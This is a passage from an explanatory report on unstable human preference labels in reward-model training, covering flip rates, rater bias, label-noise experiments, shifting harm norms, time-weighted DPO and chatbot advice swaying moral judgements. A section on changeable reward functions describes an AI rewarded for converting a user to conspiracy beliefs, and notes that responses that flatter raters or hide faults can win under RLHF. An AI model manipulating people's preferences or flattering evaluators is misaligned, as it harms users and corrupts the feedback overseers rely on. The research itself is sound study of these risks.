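Real flip rates vary a lot, as the easy and hard pairs of kidney patients showed. In the retest of AI responses, the formula gives a flip rate of 0.15 for strong preferences and 0.29 for slight ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) both assume that the flip rate depends on the responses, and propose training methods that account for this.

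When people flip often because their preference is weak, the flips only shrink an already small gap between the two responses' rewards. The reward model may rank the responses wrongly when most people share a preference but need some effort to see why one response is better.

Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child. Response C gives a dangerous dose. Response A gives the right dose in the middle of a long technical explanation, and response B gives a dose that is somewhat too high, in plain and friendly words. Raters who read carefully would usually prefer both A and B to C, but they make more mistakes with A because it is harder to read:

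| Comparison | Usual preference | Flip rate | Recorded share | Gap without flips | Gap with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 90% | 0.30 | 66% | 2.20 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 75% | 0.05 | 72.5% | 1.10 | 0.97 |

The reward model learns to score B above A, so training would favour the friendly overdose. Each comparison still has the right winner, so a developer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Comparing A with B directly could correct the ranking, but workers in Anthropic's process saw only two responses at each turn.

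### Errors that raters share

Random flips can cancel out even when each comparison has a single label, because a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons. Errors that raters share don't cancel. If raters score harm on a scale and we average the scores of *n* raters, the expected squared error is:

b² + s²/n

Here *b* is the amount by which all raters lean in one direction, and *s* is the typical size of one rater's random error. On a scale from 0 to 100, if *b* is 5 points and *s* is 20, the typical error is 20.6 points for one rater and 6.4 for the average of 25 raters. Hiring more raters cannot bring the typical error below 5 points.

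When raters share a bias in their comparisons, the model learns to reward whatever the bias favours. If raters pick the politer of two equally harmful responses as the better one 60% of the time, the model learns a bonus for politeness of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that bonus more precise but doesn't remove it. If the leniency that Ghafouri and colleagues found among inconsistent raters is real, it wouldn't average out either.

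### What flips do to reported accuracy

Developers test a reward model by checking how often it predicts choices it hasn't seen, and raters flip on those too. If a model matches raters' usual choices a share *a* of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the flips, then:

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e)a

With a flip rate of 0.15, even a perfect model would score only 85%.

For example, the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of people's strong preferences between two AI responses, compared with 59.6% for a language model asked to judge the responses directly. If those preferences had a flip rate of 0.15, the two models would have matched people's usual choices about 83% and 64% of the time, and the reward model's lead would be 19 points instead of 13. This correction is rough because the flip rate comes from only 46 repeated choices.

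Accuracy figures can also be too high, because many developers test a classifier against the majority label for each item and so ignore the raters who disagreed. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how often a classifier agrees with individual people, after removing the effect of flips. They used the formula above to estimate flip rates in Jigsaw, a collection of 1.8 million online comments, each labelled toxic or not by several raters. Raters had labelled some comments more than once, giving about 100,000 repeated labels.

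Too few raters had labelled the same comment repeatedly to measure a flip rate for each comment, so Gordon and colleagues grouped comments by how much raters disagreed about them and calculated one rate per group. In the group where 55% to 60% of raters chose the same label, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which corresponds to a flip rate of 0.176. The average flip rate across the dataset was 0.122.

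They then worked backwards from the recorded labels to people's usual ones. With two possible labels, the correction reverses the earlier formula:

p = (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 60% of raters called a comment toxic and the flip rate was 0.176, about 65% would probably call it toxic most of the time. The correction is small, so most of the disagreement on such a comment is between people who hold different views.

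The researchers found the best score any classifier could reach by imagining one that always predicts the majority label. They measured both this and a real classifier by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Labels used for testing | Classifier that always predicts the majority | Real classifier |
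|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each comment | 1.0 | 0.973 |
| Each rater's estimated usual label | 0.734 | 0.726 |
| Each rater's label as recorded | 0.697 | Not reported |

A classifier that looked almost perfect was therefore close to a much lower maximum score. The imaginary classifier identified only 49.4% of the usual labels that were "toxic", because the majority had outvoted the people who gave the rest. Flips explain little of this. Removing them raised the score from 0.697 to 0.734, and disagreement between people accounts for the remaining gap to 1.0.

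Gordon and colleagues could partly check their method because in 2,662 cases a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times. They treated the most frequent label as that rater's usual one. Their correction brought ROC AUC 35.5% closer to the figure calculated from these usual labels, but left most of the error in place.

### Four hundred people choosing between kidney patients

The best evidence on how real instability affects a trained model comes from the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. They recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions over two weeks, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. As in the earlier kidney study, six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. Seven of the eight features favoured the same patient in the two easiest pairs, while four favoured each patient in the two hardest.

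On average, people departed from their own usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. These figures are already flip rates, but they are probably a little low because the researchers counted whichever patient a person chose more often as the usual choice. Someone who tossed a coin for all six answers over three sessions would appear to depart from their usual choice only about 34% of the time.

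People again flipped more often when the pair was close, when they answered slowly, and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise. These patterns don't rule out chance, though, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more random flips on close pairs.

The researchers also compared models of the same person from different sessions, as in the earlier study, but corrected the agreement between models for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, with a correlation of −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions.

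They then divided participants at the median on both measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their models:

| People | Repeated answers | Session models | Pattern over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 | More stable | More stable | Began with a fairly simple rule and relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| 49 | More stable | Less stable | Simplified in the same way, but from a more complex starting point |
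| 55 | Less stable | More stable | Kept using many features, with little change |
| 153 | Less stable | Less stable | Used the most features and kept changing how much weight they gave each one |

People in the first two groups may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't show which happened.

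The evidence that the last group kept revising its priorities is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in people's weights, but they calculated that total by adding up the size of each change between sessions, so it could only grow. Each model also learned from just 60 choices, so random answers would make the weights vary even if a person's priorities stayed the same. People in this group answered faster than those in the third group, so some may have been less careful.

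### Harder to predict, and harder over time

Keswani and colleagues next trained AI models to predict the choices. They trained two kinds of small neural network, one of them built on the Bradley-Terry model, on 80% of one person's choices and had them predict the rest. They also trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on half of everyone's pooled choices.

The Bradley-Terry networks made 16 more wrong predictions per 100 in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The other individual networks showed a similar difference. The pooled model made only 5 more per 100, but its error rate was higher than that of the individual networks in all four groups.

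The pooled model also did slightly worse (by 0.03) on the most stable group than on the two mixed groups. Someone who follows a firm personal rule is easy to predict from their own past choices, but other people's choices may reveal little about that rule. A developer who pools everyone's judgements could therefore serve some very consistent people badly.

People with unstable judgements also flipped on the choices used for testing, so the higher error rates don't prove that the networks learned the wrong rules for them. If the least stable group had a flip rate 15 percentage points higher on those choices, even a model that always predicted each person's usual choice would make 15 more errors per 100 choices in that group.

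Another test gives better evidence that the changes in people's choices weren't all random. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones. In the least stable group, the network made more errors the later the test session was. The increase was statistically significant after training on the first, third or fourth session, and just missed significance after the second (p = 0.06). Independent random flips would cause the same number of errors however much time had passed, so some of these people's choices probably drifted within days.

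The study tested much simpler models than the ones behind chatbots, on patients described by eight numbers. It shows that people whose judgements are unstable are harder to predict, but we can't infer from it how a reward model would respond to the same instability in judgements of text.

### Training on labels swapped on purpose

For text, researchers usually create the instability themselves. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure of reversing a fixed share of comparisons chosen at random. This corresponds to the uniform flipping in the derivation above.

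Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied it to Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 helpfulness and harm comparisons. He trained two sizes of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on data with up to half of the labels reversed. The smaller model's results were:

| Labels reversed | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the model trained on the original labels |
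|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy so little that a developer would hardly notice, but it changed which response the model ranked higher in one test pair in nine. Some of those changes may be harmless, because two responses with nearly equal scores can easily swap places.

As the derivation predicts, the gaps between scores shrank well before accuracy fell. The average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one. The formula predicts that gaps will halve by the time 25% of labels are wrong, so the larger model's gaps shrank more slowly than expected. Wu suggests that still larger models might tolerate more errors, but could also learn subtler shortcuts that make the damage harder to detect.

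As the labels became less reliable, the smaller model's scores depended more on a shortcut, the length of the response. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the choices with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less the selection improved the responses. With 50% reversed, selection was no better than picking at random. The scores from the model trained on those labels still rose as the number of responses increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

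Wu also reversed 30% of labels selectively. Reversing the pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed what the models had learned, while reversing the clearest pairs did much less harm. This supports the concern about uneven flipping, but the test was harsher than real life because he reversed all the close pairs. A rater who can't decide between two responses would get only about half of such pairs wrong.

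*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar resilience to random errors. Its reward models scored 0.843 on a standard test after training on clean labels, and 0.757 after half the labels had become arbitrary. An arbitrary choice between two responses is right half the time, so this is closer to flipping 25% of the labels than 50%.

### How many labels were already wrong?

Anthropic's dataset contained unstable judgements before anyone added more, but estimates of how many vary widely. Wu puts the existing noise at 10% to 15%, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's workers and its researchers. If every disagreement came from a flipped label, and both groups flipped labels equally often, that agreement rate would imply nearly 25% noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates 39%.

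A flip rate of 39% is hard to believe, because raters would then repeat only about 52% of their choices, and people in the retest of AI responses repeated 68%. The 39% estimate probably includes comparisons on which people hold different but stable views.

*RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human labels on the 25% of comparisons in the dataset where a reward model disagreed with them. A language model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the original labels. This suggests that many of the human labels were mistaken, although this method could also reverse a sound minority judgement just because it was unusual.

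Asking raters to check their answers may not uncover many mistakes. In another experiment, Wu had 50 people choose the better AI response in each of 20 pairs and then explain their choices. For four of the pairs, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They objected in only 9% of these cases.

They may still have had a preference. In about a third of the cases, their explanation still described the response they had originally chosen, and it clearly defended the substituted one in only 21%. The page also showed just one response, so they couldn't compare the two again.

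### Simulated flips and real ones

None of these experiments trained a reward model for text on measured within-rater instability. Wu leaves retesting to future research. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retested people's choices but didn't test how a model trained on the less consistent ones would perform.

Random swaps probably understate the problem, because real raters change their answers more often on hard comparisons and can lean in the same direction. A direct test would have the same raters judge the same comparisons twice, some weeks apart, then train one group of reward models on the first set of answers and another on the second. Models trained on the same answers also differ a little by chance, so the effect of the raters' changed answers would be measured by how much more models disagreed between groups than within them.

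## What happens when the standard moves after training?

A trained model keeps applying the standard of the people who labelled its data, even if most people have since changed their minds. Developers can retrain it on newer judgements, but they may then mistake a temporary shift for a lasting change, or train on opinions that an AI helped to form. There is fairly good evidence that people use some words for harm more broadly than they did a few decades ago, but much less on whether raters would judge the same text differently today.

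### Telling drift from wavering

A rater who wavers keeps returning to a usual answer. If that usual answer drifts, the rater will agree even less often with their earlier judgements as the years pass.

Suppose raters repeat a share *A* of their labels after a few weeks, and over the following years their usual label changes on a share *c* of the items. If they waver as much as before, the share of their original labels that they repeat will be:

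long-gap agreement = (1 − c)A + c(1 − A)

The hate-speech raters repeated 74.5% of their labels within weeks. If their usual label then changed on 10% of the texts, they would repeat about 69.6%. Someone who saw only the second figure would probably attribute nearly all the disagreement to wavering.

Drift matters most for training when people move in the same direction, because moves in opposite directions leave the majority view where it was. Some shifts are fast. Levari and colleagues' participants became stricter within one sitting as unethical proposals became rarer, and the least stable people in the larger kidney study seem to have drifted within days. What a whole society counts as harmful changes too slowly for a two-week retest to detect.

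### Have ideas of harm widened?

In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that psychologists had been stretching their concepts of harm. A concept can creep outwards to cover new kinds of case, such as bullying at work as well as at school, and downwards to cover milder cases, such as a single cutting remark. Haslam traced both movements in six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. If raters' standards crept downwards in the same way, they would start to label borderline responses as harmful.

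Researchers have tested the idea by measuring how words are used in large collections of text. If a word appears in more varied contexts than it used to, its meaning has probably broadened. Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019), in *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, studied five words in psychology abstracts from 1980 to 2019 and found evidence that several had broadened. A later and more detailed study, *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, found that most of the concepts it covered had become both broader and milder.

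Other results go against the theory. In 2023 Xiao, Baes and colleagues, a team that included Haslam, expected "anxiety" and "depression" to have become milder too. Instead, they found that the words appearing near both terms had become more severe on average, in general American text as well as in psychology abstracts. Concept creep therefore looks like a common pattern with exceptions.

These studies also measure word use, and much of the text comes from academic psychology. Psychologists might be using "trauma" more broadly simply because they have begun to study new topics. The studies don't show that a person who would have called a chatbot's reply harmless in 2016 would call it harmful now.

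### New labels for old datasets

Having new raters label old texts should give more direct evidence. Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023) did this in *Harmful Language Datasets* with about 1,000 texts from existing collections of harmful language. They used five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and a broad one that covered all four. Raters saw the same examples each time, and only the term and its definition changed.

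Agreement between raters was low and varied between batches of texts. It was steadiest for "toxic" and for the broad definition, but Krippendorff's alpha was still below 0.5. Using a dataset's original definition didn't make the new labels more consistent. For example, raters labelled texts from a hate-speech collection more consistently when judging whether the texts were toxic than when judging whether they were hateful.

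Most of this tells us about definitions and very little about the passage of time. But in two cases the new raters used the definition that belonged to the original dataset, so we can compare old and new labels without a change of definition. Korre and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset's old labels and tested it on other texts from the same dataset:

| Dataset and definition | Accuracy on the old labels | Accuracy on the new labels |
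|---|---|---|
| Tweets, hate speech | 82% | 64% |
| Wikipedia comments, toxicity | about 74% | 85% |

If norms had changed generally, the classifiers should have matched the new labels less well in both rows. In the second row they matched better, so the results are more likely due to differences between the groups of raters, or to chance. Each batch contained only 50 texts from each dataset. The new raters also had to answer test questions correctly, and if the answers came from the old labels, this check would have excluded the people whose standard had changed.

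Other relabelling projects changed something else as well. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) let raters give a text several labels at once, and concludes that this may not raise agreement but may better reflect context and the diversity of raters. In *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, a pilot study of a widely used sexism dataset, labels seemed to depend on raters' ethnicity but not on their attitudes as measured by two psychological surveys. A group with a different ethnic mix could therefore produce different labels even if nobody had changed their mind. The same caution applies to Abercrombie and colleagues' finding that the majority of their raters matched older hate-speech labels only 71.7% of the time.

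None of these projects kept the definition, the instructions and the mix of raters the same over several years, which researchers would have to do to measure a change in norms.

### How a model keeps an old standard

The input to a reward model usually includes a prompt and a response but no date, and the model's scores stay the same until someone retrains it. Suppose 40% of raters call a joke harmful when a developer collects the data, and 65% would do so five years later. The model still scores the joke as one that most people find harmless. The developer may not notice, because the test data were set aside from the same collection and have the old labels, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't fall.

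A model can also become outdated when the norm stays the same but the language changes. For example, people have long disapproved of insults, but "snowflake" became one only more recently. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 such words, which gained a derogatory meaning while keeping their ordinary one. It cites earlier work in which hate-speech classifiers scored more than 10 to 15% worse on texts from a different period than their training data. Language models trained mostly on recent text also tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it always had been. To avoid this, Franzese and colleagues gave their model only a word's definitions, not the word itself.

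*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most were worse at recognising hateful posts among the later ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60 on F1, a measure that combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its "hateful" labels that are correct.

F1 also drops when hateful posts become rarer, and this probably explains much of the fall, rather than outdated models. One small model in the test never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labelled everything harmless, its scores imply that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. With that change, the F1 of a model that caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of the others in both years would have fallen from 0.76 to 0.63. GPT-4o did only slightly worse.

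Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that models with high scores on four standard hate-speech tests did not reliably do better on the dated posts. The rank correlations were slightly negative (−0.15 to −0.28), but all the confidence intervals included zero. The dates show when the posts were written, not when they were labelled, and the researchers didn't try to separate changes in language from changes in what people find offensive.

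Updating a model creates a different problem, because its scores for the same text can change. Many researchers measure the toxicity of language models with Perspective API, an automatic scoring tool that its makers retrain from time to time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored a well-known set of prompts in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The tool had rated 21,744 of them as toxic in 2020, but only 11,676 in February 2023. Retraining can also fix earlier errors and biases, so the drop doesn't show that people had become more tolerant.

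The change still affected research. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old outputs from a public comparison of 37 language models, one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, even though the model had not changed. Updating a standard keeps it from becoming outdated, but makes old and new results hard to compare unless someone rescores the old outputs.

### Giving older comparisons less weight

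If a dataset covers several years, a developer could simply pay more attention to the recent part. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose a formal way of doing this. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change over time, then estimate today's scores by giving each comparison the weight:

weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

*T* is the present time step, *t* is the step at which the rater made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. In many of the tests, γ is 0.95, so a comparison from the latest step counts in full, one from ten steps earlier counts 60%, and one from 50 steps earlier counts 8%. If γ were 1, all comparisons would count equally, as in ordinary training.

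Son and colleagues apply these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first building a separate reward model. They call the result non-stationary DPO.

To see what the weights do, suppose a developer collects 100 comparisons of responses A and B every year for five years. I've set γ at 0.5, so each year counts half as much as the next. In the first case below, raters really change their minds after the third year. In the second, 60% of raters prefer A for the first four years, then an alarming news story temporarily puts people off A in the fifth.

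| | Share preferring A, years 1 to 5 | All years equal | Recent years weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting change | 70%, 70%, 70%, 30%, 30% | 54% | 39% |
| Passing swing | 60%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 40% | 56% | 49.7% |

In the first case, most raters now prefer B, but equal weights put A ahead. The weighting corrects this. In the second case, the weighting gives the one unusual year slightly more weight than the four ordinary years combined, so B wrongly comes out just ahead.

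Even without a swing, the weighting makes the result more sensitive to ordinary wavering, because the 500 weighted comparisons in this example are only about as informative as 282 equally weighted ones. The paper's guaranteed limit on the method's error also shrinks more slowly as data is added. It shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas the limit for standard methods that assume fixed preferences shrinks with the square root. Halving the limit would therefore take 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

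Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, and found that it worked well when preferences changed. They simulated a sudden change by switching from one automatic scoring model to another partway through the data. When most of the preferences changed and the change came late in the data, non-stationary DPO predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. They also simulated gradual drift by blending survey answers from the United States into those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. In that test, non-stationary DPO's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for the standard methods.

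Non-stationary DPO also did as well as ordinary DPO in a test where preferences didn't change, which seems to contradict my second example. But the labels in that test came from a scoring model, which is more consistent than people. There was little noise to average out, so the older comparisons were less useful than they would be with human raters.

A developer also has to choose γ. The theoretical choice depends on how much preferences have changed in total, and in one set of experiments the researchers calculated γ from the step at which they had changed the preferences. With real raters, a developer wouldn't know how much preferences had changed or when.

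### When the AI changes the person

The standard may also move because of the model itself. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an AI that can change the preferences by which people judge it. They show that it then matters a great deal which point in time those preferences are taken from.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or leave him alone. Bob starts out disliking such material and gives the first item a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then gives each further item +100. If the AI leaves him alone, he goes back to his original views. The table shows what the AI would do if its developer trained it to get the highest total score.

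| Preferences that count | Bob starts as a sceptic | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: those he had at the start | Leave him alone | Keep him a believer, and convert him again if he changes his mind |
| Current: those he has at each moment | Convert him | Keep him a believer |
| Final: those he has at the end | Convert him | Keep him a believer |

Targeting either current or final preferences rewards the AI for making people easier to please. If the target is current preferences, the AI loses 100 points on the first item but soon makes up for it with later ones. It loses nothing if the target is final preferences, because the converted Bob approves of everything that converted him.

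Using Bob's initial preferences removes that reward, but it also prevents him from changing his mind for good reasons. Nor does it reliably prevent influence. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes.

Carroll and colleagues argue that we often can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes in a person's views are legitimate. We may be inclined to side with the sceptical Bob. Now suppose instead that Bob starts out thinking a kind of joke is harmless, and the AI can show him how it hurts people. Most of us would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers are the same.

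They compare eight targets and find problems with all of them. The most cautious one allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI at all. In Bob's case, the AI would have to do nothing.

They consider RLHF closest to the final-preferences target because raters judge a response after reading it. A response that flatters the rater or hides its faults can therefore win by changing the judgement. The match is looser than the example suggests, since reading one answer is unlikely to change a rater much. But small influences could add up over thousands of responses and several generations of models.

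Non-stationary DPO could make this worse because it gives more weight to recent comparisons. If AI systems are gradually changing what people accept, the newest judgements are the most affected.

### Moral advice from a chatbot

AI advice can change people's moral judgements. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, using various wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT gave arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley problem.

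People who read an argument for sacrificing one person to save others were more likely to approve of doing so, whether that meant diverting a trolley or pushing a man off a bridge. In the bridge case, the argument reversed the majority verdict. Telling people that the argument came from a chatbot instead of a human moral adviser made little difference.

Most participants didn't notice the effect on themselves. When the researchers asked whether they would have given the same verdict without the advice, 80% said yes. But the verdicts participants thought they would have given without the advice also varied with the advice they had read.

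The analysis included only the 767 people (41%) who correctly recalled what the advice was and who had given it. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, but people who remember advice have probably paid more attention to it, so the effect across all participants may be smaller. Because everyone received advice, the experiment shows how far apart the two kinds of advice pushed people, but not how far either kind moved them from what they would have judged without advice.

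*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, although some decisions hardly changed, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were more easily influenced. Trust in AI didn't explain this, so choosing raters who distrust AI may not keep its advice from influencing their labels.

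*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, published in December 2025, examines whether ChatGPT's moral leanings changed between two versions. Such a change could matter for training because a new version of a popular chatbot could shift millions of people's moral judgements in the same direction at once, whereas a human adviser influences only a few people.

None of these participants were professional raters, and a person who judges one trolley problem may be easier to influence than someone who applies written guidelines all day. But the same thing could happen when an AI suggests a label or criticises a response before the rater judges it. Suppose 60% of raters would call a response harmful on their own, the AI suggests "safe", and 30% of raters follow the suggestion regardless of their own view. Only 42% would then call it harmful, so the majority label would change to "safe".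 Hiring more raters wouldn't help, as with other errors that raters share.

The raters would also look more reliable. If they repeat 74.5% of their labels unaided, and the 30% who follow the AI receive the same suggestion both times, the repeat rate rises to about 82%. A developer could mistake this increase for a more stable human standard, when it comes from raters following the same AI suggestion twice.

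Assistance can still improve labels that depend on facts, such as whether a medical answer recommends a dangerous dose. A developer could measure how much it also changes moral judgements by withholding the suggestions from a random group of raters and comparing the labels. Asking raters whether the AI influenced them would reveal much less, since most participants in Krügel and colleagues' study thought it hadn't.

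## What can make the training target steadier?

Detailed written instructions seem to improve raters' consistency more than any other remedy does, but someone then has to decide what counts as harmful. Developers can also measure the instability, choose different raters, correct for it during training, or have an AI do the judging. Researchers have rarely tested any of these remedies by asking the same raters to repeat their judgements.

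### Repeating some of the questions

A developer can measure how often raters change their answers by repeating some questions. In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked ten people which of five actions they would like a robot to take in each of 1,800 scenarios. Twenty scenarios appeared a second time, unlabelled as repeats, which added only about 1% to the work.

Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency, though. If a rater gives the same yes/no label on 15 of 20 repeated items, the 95% confidence interval around that 75% is roughly 19 points either way. With 20 repeats from each of 100 raters, the average is accurate to within a few points. Repeats are therefore better for measuring the stability of a task or a type of item than for grading individual raters.

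### Letting raters say they have no preference

Participants in the robot study could select several actions if they liked them equally, and on average they selected 2.24 of the five. Raters who have to pick the more harmful of two responses can't mark a tie, so if the two seem equally harmful and they choose at random, their choice looks the same in the data as a firm judgement.

A developer can count an answer of "equally harmful" as half a win for each response, which pulls their scores closer together in the Bradley-Terry model. An answer of "I don't know" contains no information about the responses, so the developer should leave it out.

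Both options leave less data, as does keeping only strong preferences. Raters may also use "I don't know" to skip difficult items, which are often the ones a developer most needs help with.

### Weighting or dropping unsteady raters

Zhang and colleagues used the repeated scenarios to give steadier people more influence. Each person's weight was:

weight = select-or-reject decisions that stayed the same / all repeated decisions

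Twenty scenarios with five actions each give 100 such decisions. The researchers applied the weights only when averaging a model's test scores across the ten people, so the weights didn't affect the labels or the training. The study also excluded harmful content, so it can't show how the method would work on harm labels.

This weighting is very gentle. Someone who selected actions at random, at the average rate of 2.24 out of five, would match their earlier decisions about 50.5% of the time. Alongside nine perfectly consistent people, they would have about 5% of the total weight, compared with 10% if everyone counted equally. Weighting by Cohen's kappa would reduce their influence to about zero.

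A stricter filter can remove genuine uncertainty along with noise, which can shift the balance of labels. Suppose 40% of raters always call a joke harmful, 30% always call it safe, and the remaining 30% are torn and call it harmful a third of the time. Half of the labels will be "harmful". If the developer drops the torn raters, that share rises to 57%, even though nobody has changed their view.

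The people a filter removes may also think differently from the rest. In the larger kidney study, the least stable group made up 153 of 404 participants and considered the most patient features. Dropping them would favour people with simpler rules. The PluriHarms simulations suggested that filtering can also change majority harm labels.

It would be safer to filter raters by their consistency on easy items, where people in the earlier kidney study hardly ever wavered. Raters who often waver on these items are probably careless, whereas wavering only on hard items may just reflect their difficulty.

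### Choosing the most informative questions

Developers can also try to learn more from fewer questions. In active learning, a program updates its model of a person after every answer, then picks the next comparison it expects to be most informative. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two such methods with asking random questions, using simulated people with unstable moral preferences.

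One of the methods still did better than asking random questions when the simulated people wavered only on close decisions. It also recovered well when their priorities changed, if the cases had few features. When the cases had many features and people's priorities changed drastically, both methods did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes worse, because they relied on out-of-date answers. These were simulations, so we don't know how often real raters change enough for this to matter.

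### Fixing the standard or asking for the rater's own

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions ask for the rater's own view, while prescriptive instructions ask the rater to apply a standard that somebody else has written. The researchers tested both by giving three groups of 20 people the same 200 Twitter posts:

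| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no real difference. Raters who received it disagreed about much the same posts as raters asked for their personal view, probably because they used their own judgement for whatever the definition left out. Abercrombie and colleagues also gave their raters only a short definition and a few examples, and detailed guidelines might well have raised the 74.5% repeat rate in their study.

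Röttger and colleagues measured only agreement between raters, but we can draw a cautious inference about stability. If raters waver independently, they should on average agree with themselves at least as often as with each other. An agreement rate of 93.7% would then mean an average flip rate of at most about 6%, compared with at least 15% for the hate-speech raters. A retest would have to confirm this, because the raters could all drift in the same direction over time.

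Prescriptive instructions are hard to write because the writers need to know the subject and foresee difficult cases. The guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Raters need training to apply such rules, and must still use their own judgement where the rules have gaps. Choosing the standard can also shut out minority views. However, outsiders can read a published standard and object to it, which they can't do with raters' private intuitions.

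Descriptive instructions suit developers who want to know how opinions differ. Representing a population may take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and a majority vote would discard the differences between their opinions. These developers also need retests, because a disagreement between raters could reflect either different beliefs or a mistake.

### Do reasons and discussion help?

There is little evidence that giving reasons makes moral judgements more stable. Some of the people interviewed about kidney patients changed a view while explaining it, and people in Wu's experiment rarely objected when they had to explain a choice he had swapped. Giving reasons could even make raters look steadier than they are, because someone who remembers their explanation may repeat the label that goes with it.

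Raters' reasons can still show why a label changed. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record both the label for each item and the guidelines that apply to it, since the link between the two is normally lost. If a rater marks a post as a threat in March and as an insult in April, the developer can see that the two rules need a clearer boundary. A retest in which only some raters had to give reasons would show whether giving reasons also makes labels more stable.

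### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Closely supervised experts labelled abuse very consistently in *ConvAbuse*, so developers might hope that using experts would make labels steadier. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, using detailed descriptions of each score.

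The raters still agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities. Anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor.

Responses that might support suicidal thoughts or self-harm were among those the experts disagreed about most. The experts' ratings differed from their shared average by 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses about ADHD. The paper's abstract puts suicide and self-harm first, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602).

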